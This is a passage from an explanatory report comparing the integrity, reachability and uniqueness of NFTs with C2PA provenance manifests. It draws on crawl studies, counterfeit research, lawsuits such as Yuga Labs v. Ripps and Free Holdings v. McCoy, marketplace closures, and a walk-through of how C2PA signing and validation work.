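A working link may lead to a different picture from the one the buyer saw. Das and colleagues compared the metadata links of 3,079,139 tokens across their three crawls and found that 2.89% of the links changed between June and September 2021, and another 1.15% changed by December.

Many more issuers could make such changes. *A Deep Dive into NFT Rug Pulls* (2023) is a study of projects whose creators take buyers' money and disappear. It found 997 projects, or 13.3% of those examined, with a function that let only the contract's owner replace a token's link. One project, scorpio.world, had used it 781 times.

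Balduf and colleagues found that metadata links changed even for expensive art. Of their 51 contracts, 19 had changed a link at least once, although buyers of nearly all the works would have expected the links to stay the same. The reasons they identified were mostly innocent. Some projects had replaced a teaser image with the finished art at launch, and one had updated its metadata because its homepage had moved. Buyers still had to trust the issuer not to misuse the ability to change links.

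These counts miss any file that a server's owner replaced behind an unchanged link. Wang and colleagues found an example in MegaCryptoPolis, a game that had moved to another blockchain. The images of 94,749 of its old tokens now all showed the same sign, reading "MOVED TO MATIC". A crawler that only tests whether a link works would count all of these tokens as working.

### Duplicates and counterfeits

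Wang and colleagues compared the hashes of the files they had retrieved and found duplicates in 2,653 contracts, or 21.48% of the total. That total again includes the empty contracts. Among contracts with files they could reach, the share was at least 40%.

The amount of duplication depends on whether one counts distinct files or tokens. Of the 1,412,662 distinct files, 96% occurred only once. The other 57,079 occurred about 26 times on average, so roughly half of the retrieved files were identical to at least one other.

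Much of the duplication did not involve theft. About 78% of the repeated files occurred within a single contract, where the issuer may have wanted many tokens to share a picture, as with identical membership passes. The other 12,688 files appeared in more than one contract. Many of these contracts had similar names, which could mean someone had copied a collection or the original issuer had released a new version. For example, four contracts named Su Squares shared 10,000 image links.

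Near copies, like the drawing Ben altered by one pixel, have different hashes from the originals, so Wang and colleagues also compared the images' visual fingerprints. At the coarsest setting, the share of repeated values rose from about 4% to 7%, and some of that increase probably came from collections that use one design in several colours. Finer settings made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that near copies were not yet a severe problem.

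Das and colleagues searched for counterfeits on OpenSea in three ways:

- They compared collection names and found 322 pairs in which a name differed by at most two characters from that of a collection OpenSea had verified. In a random sample of 100 pairs, two researchers agreed that 11 of the imitators also had misleadingly similar images. OpenSea had already removed another 11.
- They compared image links and found about 2.4 million that had at least one exact duplicate. This comparison covered every pair of links, so it would also have picked up tokens from the same collection that shared a picture on purpose.
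- They compared fingerprints of nearly 10 million images, ignoring matches within a collection, and found 59,425 matching pairs. In a sample of 100 pairs, 90 looked identical.

The fingerprint comparison gives the best evidence of copying between collections, but it can't show who had permission. An artist may release the same work in two collections, and some projects invite other people to reuse their art. OpenSea's verification badge didn't help buyers much either. Over six months in 2021, the marketplace removed 4.88% of its verified collections and 4.78% of the others.

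In *Cybersquatting in Web3*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tried to separate imitators from authorised spin-offs. They examined 220,918 NFT contracts created up to September 2023. They generated misspellings and variations of the names of 996 popular collections, then looked for other collections that used them. They criticised the earlier name comparison for skipping short names, which meant it would miss an imitation of the popular Azuki collection, and for confusing unrelated projects such as CryptoCars and CryptoDads.

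To reduce false alarms, Ma, He and colleagues excluded any collection that was older than the supposed original or made by the same team. They then required each remaining collection to meet four of five criteria, including a collapse in price, an end to social media activity and images that resembled the supposed original's. They identified 8,019 collections imitating 654 projects.

The study estimated that more than 670,000 victims lost a total of $59.26 million. Both figures are uncertain. The study counts everyone who paid to mint or buy one of these tokens as a victim, including any who knew what they were buying. An honest project that failed when the market crashed could also have met several of the criteria.

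The most widely repeated figure on plagiarism came from OpenSea, and it was wrong. In January 2022 the company limited its free minting tool to 50 items per user, then withdrew the limit after complaints. To explain the limit, OpenSea tweeted on 27 January that over 80% of the items made with the tool were "plagiarized works, fake collections, and spam". News headlines repeated the figure, including Vice's *More Than 80% of NFTs Created for Free on OpenSea Are Fraud* and PetaPixel's *Over 80% of NFTs Minted for Free on OpenSea Were Fake* (2022).

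OpenSea corrected the statement on 16 February. In a new tweet, which appears in Gizmodo's *More Than 80%*, the company explained that 80% of the NFTs it removed for violations had come from the free tool. This is a very different claim. Suppose OpenSea removed 1,000 tokens, 800 of them made with the tool. If people had made 100,000 tokens with the tool in total, only 0.8% of those would have been removed. OpenSea did not give the total, so the proportion of plagiarised items remains unknown. A proportion based on removals would also leave out any stolen work that the company had not found.

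Researchers can't easily tell from the tokens themselves whether a copy was authorised. A licence in the metadata could help, but Li and colleagues found copyright or licence information in only 203 (1.2%) of the 16,784 metadata files they retrieved. They also tried to match the files against a list of 16,812 artists from the Australian Copyright Agency. The search returned 199 matches, but more than half were for an artist listed as "What", which is also a common word.

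## What lawsuits, demonstrations and platform closures showed

Crawlers can count broken links and repeated files, but they can't identify who lost out when a token failed or who could have repaired it. Lawsuits, a deliberate experiment and two recent marketplace closures provide some of that information. These cases are a poor guide to how often tokens fail, because owners sue over valuable tokens and reporters write about well-known marketplaces.

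### Two collections of the same apes

The best-documented failure of uniqueness involved the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of 10,000 tokens from the company Yuga Labs. Each token has its own number, called an Ape ID, and its own cartoon ape. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Yuga Labs, Inc. v. Ripps* (2025), Yuga began selling the tokens in April 2021 and sold out by May, at an average price of about $200. Many later resold for far more.

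In May 2022 the artist Ryder Ripps and his business partner Jeremy Cahen launched a second collection, whose tokens linked to the same ape images under the same Ape IDs. Ripps also named his contract "Bored Ape Yacht Club" and gave it Yuga's symbol, "BAYC", and nobody can change either entry. He did to a whole collection what Ben did to Ana's drawing, but openly. He had been accusing Yuga of using racist and neo-Nazi imagery. He and Cahen described their collection as satire, partly meant to "show that NFTs do not convey rights in accompanying images".

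The copies cost $100 to $200 each and also sold out, bringing in more than $1.36 million. Ripps and Cahen earned over $100,000 more in royalties when buyers resold the copies.

A buyer could tell the collections apart by comparing the two contracts' addresses, creators or creation dates. But even specialised services seem to have relied on the name. According to Yuga, the tracking website Etherscan labelled the copies with Yuga's brand, and automated programs reported sales of copies as sales of originals. On Foundation, the marketplace where Ripps first minted the copies, the collection's page showed "Bored Ape Yacht Club" in large text and his username in much smaller text. Foundation and other marketplaces removed the collection's pages in late June 2022, after Yuga sent takedown notices.

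Yuga sued that month. None of its eleven claims was for copyright infringement, so the case did not settle whether a person may mint a token that links to someone else's picture. Yuga pursued two of the claims to judgment, trademark infringement and cybersquatting (using a domain name that resembles a trademark in a bad-faith attempt to profit from it).

In 2023 a district court ruled for Yuga on both claims. It considered confusion among buyers so likely that it granted summary judgment, deciding the point without a trial. It banned Ripps and Cahen from selling products under Yuga's marks and awarded the company over $8 million, including $7 million in legal fees according to Bloomberg Law's *Bored Ape Creator Settles Case Over Now-Banned Knock-Off NFTs* (2026).

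The Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment on 23 July 2025, although it agreed with Yuga on several points. Ripps and Cahen had argued that trademark law protects the names of goods and that an NFT is not a good. They relied on a Supreme Court case about video cassettes, in which the "origin" of the goods was the company that made the cassettes, not the author of the footage. Forrest answered that NFTs are goods, because they have no physical container of this kind and people buy them as products in their own right. Satire was not a complete defence either, because Ripps and Cahen had used Yuga's marks to brand their own tokens, not only to comment on Yuga's.

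But the court held that Yuga still had to prove to a factfinder that the copies were likely to confuse buyers. It considered eight factors:

| Factor | What the court noted | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of Yuga's marks | The names were distinctive and widely known | Yuga |
| Closeness of the products | Both sets of tokens linked to the same images and numbers | Yuga |
| Similarity of the marks | Both used "BAYC", but the copies' website added "RR/" for Ryder Ripps | Unclear |
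| Actual confusion | A survey and some public mistakes suggested confusion, but other evidence suggested that interested buyers knew the difference | Neither |
| Sales channels | Ripps and Cahen sold most of the copies on their own website | Ripps and Cahen |
| Care taken by buyers | NFTs are complex, and the originals cost far more than the copies | Ripps and Cahen |
| Intent | The pair may have wanted both to criticise Yuga and to confuse buyers | Mixed |
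| Likely expansion | Both sides already sold NFTs | Neither |

Very little on the blockchain distinguished the collections. The contract name, symbol, Ape IDs and images all matched. A buyer could have noticed the difference mostly from the price, the wording on a website and Ripps's reputation as a critic of Yuga.

Forrest wrote that "by design, these name and symbol designations signify the provenance of an NFT". Buyers may well treat them that way, but ERC-721 doesn't reserve names for anyone. Yuga was using trademark law to seek exclusive use of its names, which the token standard doesn't provide.

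The opinion also compares an NFT to a baseball player's autograph, which turns a mass-produced ball into a unique object. That comparison makes tokens look more secure than they are, because a token, unlike an autograph, isn't attached to any particular copy of an image. Ripps could link his own tokens to the same pictures without forging or removing anything of Yuga's.

The parties settled in April 2026, so no factfinder decided whether the copies were likely to confuse buyers. *Yuga Labs, Inc. v. Ryder Ripps, et al*, a summary by Analysis Group, a consulting firm that had worked for Yuga, lists the terms. Ripps and Cahen accepted a permanent injunction and had to give Yuga their smart contracts, domain names and remaining tokens. The list does not mention the copies they had already sold, so a buyer who comes across one still has to compare contract addresses.

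The district court awarded legal fees of about five times what the copies had brought in. A company with a famous brand can afford such a case. An illustrator like Ana probably couldn't, and she might not have a trademark to enforce.

### What the buyer of an ape owned

Yuga's terms of sale were generous but hard to interpret. They gave each buyer the token and "the underlying Bored Ape, the Art, completely", but also a licence to use, copy and display the art for personal purposes, and to make and sell works based on it. Someone who owned the copyright outright would not have needed that licence. Forrest read the terms as granting a copyright licence.

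During the lawsuit, Yuga's chief executive said the company had granted buyers "all IP rights" and kept "none of them". Ripps and Cahen cited this as proof that Yuga no longer owned its trademarks. The court disagreed because the wording of a contract counts for more than a later remark about it, and Yuga's terms did not mention trademarks. An ape's owner could therefore sell shirts with a design based on it, but the terms gave them no right to use "Bored Ape Yacht Club" as a brand.

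These rights came from Yuga's terms, not from the token. A person who bought Ripps's copy got a token that led to the same picture, but Yuga's terms covered only its own collection. Many buyers of other NFTs had even less information about their rights, because few metadata files mention a licence. Forrest also points out that there may be no exclusive rights in the artwork behind an NFT.

The US Patent and Trademark Office and the US Copyright Office studied these questions in a joint report to Congress in March 2024. In the passages that the Ninth Circuit quotes, the report says that trademarks identify who supplies a product in NFT markets, as they do elsewhere. Without clear precedents, however, nobody could be sure how courts would assess confusion between NFTs. The Ninth Circuit has since decided that trademark law can apply to NFTs, but the settlement left how to assess confusion largely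 open.

### Two successors to the first NFT

Uniqueness can also fail over time. In the dispute over *Quantum*, an animation that Kevin McCoy registered in 2014, the original record lapsed and people claimed its history for two later records.

McCoy had used Namecoin, where an entry expires unless its owner updates it every 36,000 blocks, or roughly every 200 to 250 days. Magistrate Judge Cott (2023) gave the following history in *Free Holdings Inc. v. McCoy*, accepting the facts in the complaint as true at that stage of the case. McCoy registered the entry on 2 May 2014 under a name that was the SHA-256 hash of his GIF. The entry expired in January 2015. On 5 April 2021, during the NFT boom, a new user registered the same name, and the Canadian company Free Holdings later claimed to own it. On 28 May 2021 McCoy minted a new token for *Quantum* on Ethereum, which he and Sotheby's sold for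 $1,472,000.

Both sides could now show a connection to the 2014 record. Free Holdings controlled the name, and Namecoin still listed McCoy's original entries under it. McCoy still had the private key from the original registration, which he proved by signing a message with it.

The ledger preserved this whole history, but it could not settle which token was the original. Cott quotes an article that describes three views among blockchain users:

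- The token is the chain of transactions that begins when someone registers a name. That chain ended when the name expired, so Free Holdings had a new token with no historical value.
- The token is the name. Registering it again reactivated the old token, so Free Holdings had the original.
- The chain of transactions is new, but it represents the name, which is the real collectible and has kept its history since 2014.

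Namecoin's design partly supports each view. Registering an expired name works just like registering one nobody has used, which suggests that the result is a new token. But the software can still look up an expired name and return its old data, which suggests that the name survives.

Free Holdings sued McCoy and Sotheby's in February 2022. It objected to their statements that the Namecoin record had been "burned" or "removed", and to publicity that presented the token at auction as the first NFT. Cott dismissed the case on 17 March 2023 without having to choose among the three views. He accepted that the company had a plausible interest in the Namecoin name, but found nothing that extended this interest to *Quantum* itself, and no concrete injury from the sale. In his view, Free Holdings had shown only "an attempt to exploit open questions of ownership".

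The auction catalogue helped the defendants because Sotheby's had described the work as originally minted on Namecoin in 2014 and "preserved" on a token minted in May 2021. Careful bidders could therefore learn that they were not buying the 2014 token. News reports were less precise, and a Fox Business banner announced the sale of the "first-ever NFT". The auction's condition report, written by a firm called nameless, stated that the old entry was "effectively burned from the chain". The firm retracted the report in 2022 after Free Holdings challenged that statement.

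Free Holdings appealed, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Ownership Claims over Auction of the First NFT*. It also sued again, for breach of contract, in a New York state court, relying on a sentence that it said McCoy had put in the 2014 record: "Title transfers to whoever controls this blockchain entry." The company argued that it had accepted an offer from McCoy and become the owner of *Quantum* by taking over the lapsed name.

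McCoy replied that "control" meant possession of the private key, which he had never given to anyone. He maintained that he still owned the 2014 token, but that nobody, including him, could transfer it any more because the name had lapsed. In *Free Holdings Inc. v McCoy*, Judge Sweeney (2026) dismissed the second case on 13 February 2026 and called the sentence "fatally vague". "Title" could refer to the artwork, the token or the name, and each side could interpret "controls" in its own favour.

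Neither judge held a trial or declared one of the tokens the original. A statement of ownership like the one in the 2014 record helps a buyer only if its terms are clear enough for a court to enforce.

The hash in the old record also couldn't settle the dispute, because both sides agreed on which artwork they meant. It couldn't easily connect the two tokens either, because the 2014 hash is of a GIF and Sotheby's listed a 9-megabyte TIF with the Ethereum token. A TIF of the same image has a different hash. To document the connection, McCoy supplied an archive containing screenshots of his old wallet and the signed message.

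ERC-721 has no expiry rule like Namecoin's, so most later NFTs can't lapse this way. But their creators can mint the same work again on another blockchain, and buyers then have to decide how the new token relates to the old one.

### One token with three pictures

Moxie Marlinspike tested integrity with a token he minted in October 2021. According to Vice's *A Poop Emoji NFT Shows That Web3 Is Actually Pretty Centralized* (2022), he gave it a plain web address for its image. An app that requests a file from a server reveals its network address and usually identifies its software. The server behind the token used this information to choose which picture to send. Visitors to OpenSea saw a different picture from visitors to Rarible, another marketplace. A buyer would have seen a large poop emoji in their wallet.

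This required no hacking and was compatible with ERC-721. Marlinspike (2022), in *My first impressions of web3*, wrote that he was surprised the standard lacked a hash. Anyone who broke into an image server, or bought its domain name after it expired, could do the same thing.

A few days later OpenSea removed the token from its site without explanation, and it also disappeared from Marlinspike's wallet. The token was still on the blockchain, but a phone or browser can't practically store a copy of Ethereum, so wallets request the data from companies that do. The popular wallet MetaMask got its list of a user's NFTs from OpenSea, which was now returning an empty list. These companies didn't sign their replies, so wallets couldn't check them. Marlinspike had set out to demonstrate an integrity problem and found a reachability problem as well, because he could no longer see the record or the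 file.

skerritt.blog's *In Response to My first impressions of web3* accepts much of this but disputes Marlinspike's remark that NFTs selling for "tens, hundreds, or millions of dollars" often depended on an ordinary server. The blogger called this "a lie" and claimed that most NFTs that sold for millions used IPFS, Arweave or similar networks. Careful buyers, the blogger added, checked that an artist couldn't change or delete the image. The reply includes no data, and it concedes that many other NFTs relied on services such as Google Drive and Imgur.

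The measurements by Balduf and colleagues largely support the blogger on expensive art. But Marlinspike had included tokens worth tens of dollars, and across the whole market most tokens depended on ordinary servers. The blogger agreed with Marlinspike about wallets, having received an NFT worth £2,000 and been unable to sell it because a fault at OpenSea kept it from appearing in the wallet.

### When a marketplace closes

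Two marketplaces from the boom closed in early 2026, and the storage each had used largely determined who could keep the pictures available.

Nifty Gateway, which belonged to the cryptocurrency company Gemini, had hosted many of its artists' files itself. On 23 January 2026, Nifty Gateway (2026) announced that it would close on 23 February. In the notice, it promised customers instructions for moving their money and tokens elsewhere, but did not mention the images or metadata.

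William Peaster's article for the newsletter Bankless, *Nifty Gateway's Original Shutdown Plans Threatened Droves of NFTs* (2026), drew attention to the risk. Nifty Gateway changed its plans after the article appeared. The Block's *Nifty Gateway promises permanent NFT hosting in shutdown update* (2026) reports that on 27 January Nifty Gateway pledged to move most of the metadata and media to Arweave. The company also gave customers until 23 April to withdraw their tokens and offered to help those who missed the deadline.

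The company could not make the same promise for some tokens from 2021 or earlier, because their metadata links were permanently tied to its own servers. It committed to hosting that metadata "indefinitely". Because those links can't be changed, nobody can move the metadata to safer storage, and somebody has to keep paying for the server and domain name of a marketplace that no longer earns anything. If the domain lapsed, its next owner could change what the tokens display, as Marlinspike did with his.

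A collector who saved the files before the closure could show the picture to other people, but the token would still point to Nifty Gateway's server and could not prove that the collector's copy was genuine.

Foundation, the marketplace where Ripps had first minted his apes, closed in April 2026 after a planned sale to Blackdove fell through. The marketplace had stored its artists' files on IPFS. In a letter to users, Foundation (2026) promised to maintain its IPFS gateway until 27 April 2027 to give the community a year to adjust. Running a gateway is different from pinning, but two other sources give the same date for the end of pinning: *Foundation NFT platform shuts down, IPFS media pinning ends April 2027*, from the records of platform closures kept by the German art centre ZKM, and Peaster's *The Cryptoart Community Is Salvaging Foundation's Art*.

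After that date, the files will depend on other people to pin them. ZKM lists one work at risk, Kasper Bergholt's *Vault of the Museum of Crypto Art*, and rates the closure's impact on it as major.

Artists and collectors who used Foundation have better options than those with Nifty Gateway's older tokens. Anyone with a copy of a file can put it back on IPFS under the same content address, without permission from Foundation or any change to the contract. Volunteers had begun doing this by spring 2026, and Peaster did not regard the problem as insurmountable. Foundation described such efforts as "the underlying system working as designed".

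That is a fair description of IPFS, but the design depends on volunteers to preserve the files. They are more likely to save famous works than obscure ones, and an artist who has stopped following the NFT market may not know about the deadline. In early December 2026, volunteers had less than five months left to find and pin the remaining files.

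## What the C2PA specification ties a manifest to

A C2PA manifest normally sits inside the image file, so keeping the record and the picture together doesn't depend on a marketplace's server. The manifest must also contain a hash of the image, which ERC-721 has no field for. These two features address the weakest parts of an NFT, but people can still remove a manifest or sign someone else's picture.

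C2PA (2026) sets out the rules in version 2.3 of its technical specification, dated 5 January 2026. imgkey's *specifications index* lists a later version, 2.4, in which some details may differ. Words such as "shall" and "may" have fixed meanings in the specification, as they do in ERC-721. In its announcement of version 2.3, C2PA said it had more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard.

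### How an image generator makes a manifest

Suppose Ana, the illustrator, types a prompt into an AI image generator and gets a picture of a lighthouse as a JPEG file. The company behind the generator attaches a manifest to every picture. In outline, its software does the following:

1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One of them has to record whether the software created the picture or opened an existing one.
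2. It computes a hash of the picture and puts it in another statement, the hard binding.
3. It writes a claim, which lists all the statements with a hash of each one and gives the name of the software.
4. It signs the claim with the company's private key and attaches the company's certificate.
5. If possible, it asks a time-stamping service to certify when the signature existed.
6. It packs the statements, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds it in the JPEG.

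The label for AI generation goes into the first of these steps. C2PA's guidance for implementers gives the example of a model that generates a video from a text prompt. The software records a "created" action with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a term from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. It can also list the prompt or a user-supplied image as an input.

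The claim sorts the statements into two lists. The signer takes responsibility for those in the "created" list, which must include the hard binding. The "gathered" list holds statements from elsewhere, such as text that a user typed. The signature protects these against changes, but C2PA does not attribute them to the signer. Since version 2.3, the gathered list can include actions, so a manifest can contain an AI label that the signer doesn't vouch for. A reader would have to check which list the label is in.

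The signature covers the image indirectly, through a chain of hashes. If Ben changes one pixel of Ana's lighthouse, the image no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If he replaces that hash, the hard binding no longer matches its own hash in the claim. If he updates the claim too, the company's signature will no longer be valid, and he doesn't have the key to make a new one.

### Who counts as a trusted signer

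The company's certificate uses X.509, the same format websites use. C2PA chose established technology over inventing its own. A validator (the software that checks manifests) tests whether the certificate can be trusted by tracing it back to a certificate authority on a trust list.

Every validator has to include the authorities on C2PA's own list, which issue certificates for hardware and software. It can add other authorities and may let its users keep a private list of individual signers they trust. Two validators can therefore give different results for the same manifest even when both work correctly.

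A trust list still gives a viewer more help than ERC-721 gives a buyer, because ERC-721 leaves it to others to decide which contracts are well known. But the viewer has to look at the certificate, because the software name in the claim is just text that the software supplies, and the validation rules require only that it be present. Anyone who relied on that name could be misled like the services that mistook Ripps's contract for Yuga's.

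The time-stamp is optional, though C2PA says that software should obtain one "if possible". Suppose the company's certificate expires in June 2027. If the manifest has a trusted time-stamp from 2026, validators check whether the certificate was in force on that date, and the manifest can remain valid indefinitely. Without a time-stamp, they use the current date, so the manifest fails from June 2027 onwards, even if nobody has changed the picture or the signature. An unstamped manifest can lapse, as McCoy's Namecoin entry did, although nobody can take it over by registering it again. Software can add a missing time-stamp later, but only before the certificate expires.

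A time-stamp shows that a signature existed by a certain moment, but not when somebody made the picture, which could have been years earlier.

### Hashing a file that contains its own hash

The software has to put the hash inside the JPEG, but adding it changes the JPEG and therefore its hash. C2PA solves this with an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash does not cover.

If Ana's JPEG has 2,000,000 bytes and the software inserts 40,000 bytes of manifest data after the first 1,000, the finished file has 2,040,000 bytes. The software hashes the first 1,000 and the last 1,999,000 bytes, skips the manifest in between, and records which bytes it skipped. A validator later skips the same bytes and should get the same hash.

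The manifest's exact size is unknown until the software signs the claim, which it can't do until it has the hash. The software therefore reserves space with padding. C2PA suggests 25 kilobytes for the signature alone. The software embeds this provisional manifest, fills in the real position and hash, signs the claim, and shrinks the padding so that nothing else in the file moves. If the signature is too big for the space, the software starts again with more padding.

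For JPEG and PNG files, C2PA recommends a variant that hashes named sections of the file instead of numbered bytes. Both methods cover everything the software hasn't explicitly excluded. C2PA reports in its guidance that lists of parts to include were open to attack, because someone could add content outside the listed parts and change what viewers saw while the hash still matched.

Since version 2.2, the byte-range method has let software exclude traditional metadata as well as the manifest. This metadata includes the caption and author fields that many photo programs display. If Ana's generator excluded it, Ben could replace the name in the author field without causing a mismatch. The validator would only add an informational note about the extra exclusions, which is how Google's published validator code works.

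C2PA advises developers to include such metadata in the hash where they can, and forbids exclusions that would let someone change how programs interpret the file. The hard binding therefore covers the picture but not necessarily every byte of the file around it. Even metadata that the hash covers isn't a statement by the signer. In C2PA's example, the signer is responsible for a GPS location in a photo's ordinary metadata only if the signing software also copies it into a created statement.

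### What the results of validation mean

A validator can place a manifest in three states, and each state includes the requirements of the one above it.

| State | What the validator has established |
|---|---|
| Well-Formed | The manifest follows the format and contains the kinds of statements it must have |
| Valid | Nobody has changed the signed data, the signature matches, and the certificate was in force and not known to be revoked |
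| Trusted | The certificate leads to an authority on one of the validator's trust lists |

C2PA defines a separate result for the image, which is a valid asset if its hash matches the one in the manifest and the manifest is at least Valid. An image can fail this test even if the signature on its manifest is good, for instance if somebody has moved a genuine manifest to it from a different image.

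The C2PA specification's definitions allow a manifest to be Valid but not Trusted. This is hard to reconcile with its procedure for checking signatures, which requires the validator to reject any claim whose certificate doesn't trace back to a listed authority, before testing the signature. Developers could reasonably disagree about how to treat a manifest signed with a certificate the signer made.

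Checking for revocation is also less strict than the table may suggest. The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, for example if the key is stolen. The signing software can store proof that the certificate hadn't been revoked, and a validator can check with the authority online. But an online check could reveal which image a person is viewing, so C2PA lets validators skip it and report that they skipped it.

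If a manifest or image fails validation, applications should not show the manifest's contents, and must add a warning if they do. An application that shows nothing displays a tampered image the same way as one that nobody signed. Similarly, if a file contains two separate sets of manifests, the validator must treat both as invalid and proceed as if it had found none.

The term *trusted* could mislead, because it refers to the signer's certificate and not to whether the statements are true. There are also doubts about how well the design works in practice. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a detailed technical study, argues that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

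### Earlier versions of a picture

Ana now opens the lighthouse picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, crops it and exports the result. The program keeps the generator's manifest and adds a second one, which records that the program opened an existing picture and cropped it. The new manifest contains a hash of the cropped file and refers to the earlier picture as its parent.

C2PA calls such earlier files ingredients. An ingredient can be a parent, a component, such as one photo in a collage, or an input to an AI model. If Ana wanted to add a statement without changing the picture, the program would use an update manifest, which has no hash of its own and relies on the one in the manifest before it.

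Only the last full manifest's hash can be compared with the cropped file. The generator's manifest contains the hash of the uncropped lighthouse picture, and that picture is no longer in the file. A validator can still confirm that the company signed the generator's manifest, but it can't confirm from the cropped file alone that the program started from that picture. The program has to validate each ingredient when it adds it and record the results. A later viewer therefore relies on the program, and on whoever signed for it, to have connected the right manifest to the right picture.

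Later software can also redact statements from an ingredient's manifest, perhaps to hide where someone took a photo. It has to list what it removed, and it may not redact the actions or the hard binding. The generator's AI label is part of an action, so Ana's editing program can't delete the label from the older manifest and keep the rest. The rule doesn't stop someone from discarding all the manifests at once.

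### Manifests stored outside the file

C2PA allows people to store a manifest separately from its image, in what it calls a manifest repository. Some image formats, such as the old BMP format, can't hold a manifest. A manifest can also be larger than a small picture, and an archive may not want to alter its originals.

If a validator finds no manifest in the file, it should look elsewhere:

- The web server that delivered the image may have sent a link to the manifest.
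- The image's ordinary metadata may contain a web address for it.
- A file with the same name as the image, but ending in ".c2pa", may be stored next to it.

Each of these can break. A server can close, a company can change its web addresses, and a person who downloads the image may not notice the second file. If the validator has the manifest's location but can't retrieve it, it reports the manifest as inaccessible. Unlike the holder of an NFT with a dead link, the viewer still has the picture and loses only the provenance record.

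External storage does less damage to integrity. The server's owner can't attach the company's manifest to another picture, because the hash wouldn't match. But the image's metadata doesn't have to include a hash of the manifest along with its address, so the owner could replace the manifest with a different signed one for the same picture. The owner could also show different manifests to different visitors, much as Marlinspike's server did with images, as long as each manifest had a hash that matched the picture and an acceptable signature.

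According to the C2PA specification, when an external manifest doesn't match the image, the validator can't tell whether someone changed the image or the link led to the wrong manifest. The validator has to reject the manifest in either case.

An embedded manifest can also depend on links, because software may store a large statement on a server and put its address in the manifest. In the older method, the manifest also contains a hash of the statement, so validators can detect a substitution. They don't have to download the statement, and a dead link doesn't invalidate the manifest. Version 2.3 added a kind of reference that needs no hash, which is the closest thing in C2PA to an NFT's plain web address. C2PA limits the harm by barring references without hashes from the list of statements that the signer vouches for. The hard binding can't be stored remotely with either method.

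### One picture in four versions

Ana's uncropped lighthouse can show how the four checks work out as copies of it spread.

Ana first emails the original file to a friend. The friend's validator finds the manifest, gets the same hash and traces the certificate to a listed authority. The friend learns that the company's generator made the picture, but not that Ana wrote the prompt.

The friend then posts the picture through an app that saves it again at a slightly lower quality. If the app copies the old manifest across, the hash no longer matches and the validator rejects it. The validator would report the same error if someone had painted a shipwreck into the scene. If the app discards the manifest, the validator has nothing to check. An app that supported C2PA could avoid both outcomes by adding its own manifest, with Ana's original as the parent.

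Next, Ben takes a screenshot of the post. His computer writes a new file from the pixels on his screen, without the old manifest. The validator finds no manifest, just as it would for a picture that never had one. An invisible watermark or a fingerprint might still lead someone to a stored copy of the manifest, if the company kept one.

Finally, Ben opens the screenshot in a program that signs its exports. A well-designed program would correctly record that he opened an existing picture of unknown origin. But if the program lets him describe the lighthouse as his own new drawing, he gets a manifest with a matching hash, a valid signature and possibly a certificate from a listed authority. A validator would then give his manifest the same result as the company's.

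| Version | Integrity | Reachability | Uniqueness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | The hash matches | The record is in the file | Nothing prevents a second record | Depends on the company |
| Recompressed, with the old manifest | The hash doesn't match | The record is in the file, but validators reject it | Nothing prevents a second record | The AI label is still true, but viewers may not see it |
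| Screenshot | There is no hash to compare | The file has no record | Nothing prevents a second record | There is no statement to judge |
| Signed afresh by Ben | The hash matches Ben's file | Only Ben's record is in the file | The picture now has two valid records | False if Ben claims to have drawn it |

The manifest is clearly better than a typical NFT from the boom when the file is untouched. C2PA requires a hard binding in every manifest for a new or changed picture, whereas ERC-721 leaves content addresses optional.

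A manifest is much easier to remove than a token. Ben can't delete Ana's entry from a busy blockchain, but he can remove her manifest by pressing a button. C2PA's security document says that the standard offers no protection "against the complete removal of C2PA manifests from assets". The design is meant to expose someone who alters a manifest or removes one from a set, because the remaining data is no longer consistent, but removing all the manifests leaves no data to reveal the removal.

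In its implementation guidance, C2PA describes removing a manifest completely as "not recommended", except when software moves the manifest elsewhere and leaves a link. It gives similar advice about replacing manifests, but accepts that a publisher may want to delete the details of how a photo was taken and edited and keep only its own information. The advice may influence software developers, but it won't stop someone like Ben.

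### Whether a provenance record has to be unique

C2PA gives every manifest a long random identifier and identifies an image by its latest manifest's identifier. This resembles the claim in ERC-721 that a contract address and token number uniquely identify an asset, and it has the same limit. Ben's manifest has its own identifier, so C2PA treats his lighthouse as a different asset from Ana's, even if the two look identical.

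The rule against two sets of manifests in one file doesn't help either. It applies to each file separately, so Ana's and Ben's copies both comply. No authority keeps a list of pictures that already have a manifest, and software doesn't have to search for an existing manifest before it signs.

A defender of C2PA could reply that none of this matters, because manifests aren't used to sell scarcity. Nobody loses anything when a thousand people have copies of the lighthouse image with the same manifest. More manifests can also be useful. A photographer's camera, a news agency and a newspaper may each sign the same photo, and a reader learns more from all three than from any one.

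This reply works as long as the manifests are compatible. If the only signed account of a picture's origin is honest, and later signers either build on it or add something true, there is no reason to limit the number of records. A strict limit could also do harm, because it would need a central register, which could expose people who want to publish anonymously, and it would favour whoever registered a picture first, even if they had stolen it.

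The reply fails when two valid manifests contradict each other. The company's manifest records that an AI model generated the lighthouse, and Ben's records that he drew it. At most one can be right, and a viewer who wants to know whether the picture is AI-generated needs to find out which. Both manifests pass validation because C2PA validators check each one against its own file, and the specification has no rule for choosing between them.

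C2PA's guidance describes a conflict of this kind. A citizen journalist films civil unrest, signs the video and stores a copy of the manifest in a repository that news organisations run. Years later, someone else removes her manifest, signs the video himself and presents it as footage of a recent event. A suspicious news producer uses a watermark or fingerprint to search the repository and finds the original manifest. He compares the two videos by eye, sees that the journalist's timestamp is earlier and decides not to trust the new version.

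The producer succeeds in this example only because several optional things had happened. The journalist had stored her manifest in a repository, the manifest had a time-stamp, and the producer knew where to look. He also had to be suspicious enough to search, since the false manifest alone would have shown no sign of a problem.

The time-stamps settle that case because the dispute is about when the events took place, and footage signed years ago can't show last week's unrest. Time-stamps are weaker evidence about who made a picture. If Ana had used a generator that doesn't sign its output, Ben could have signed the lighthouse image first, and his time-stamp would be earlier than any she obtained afterwards. Artists who had never minted their work faced the same problem when strangers created the first tokens for it.

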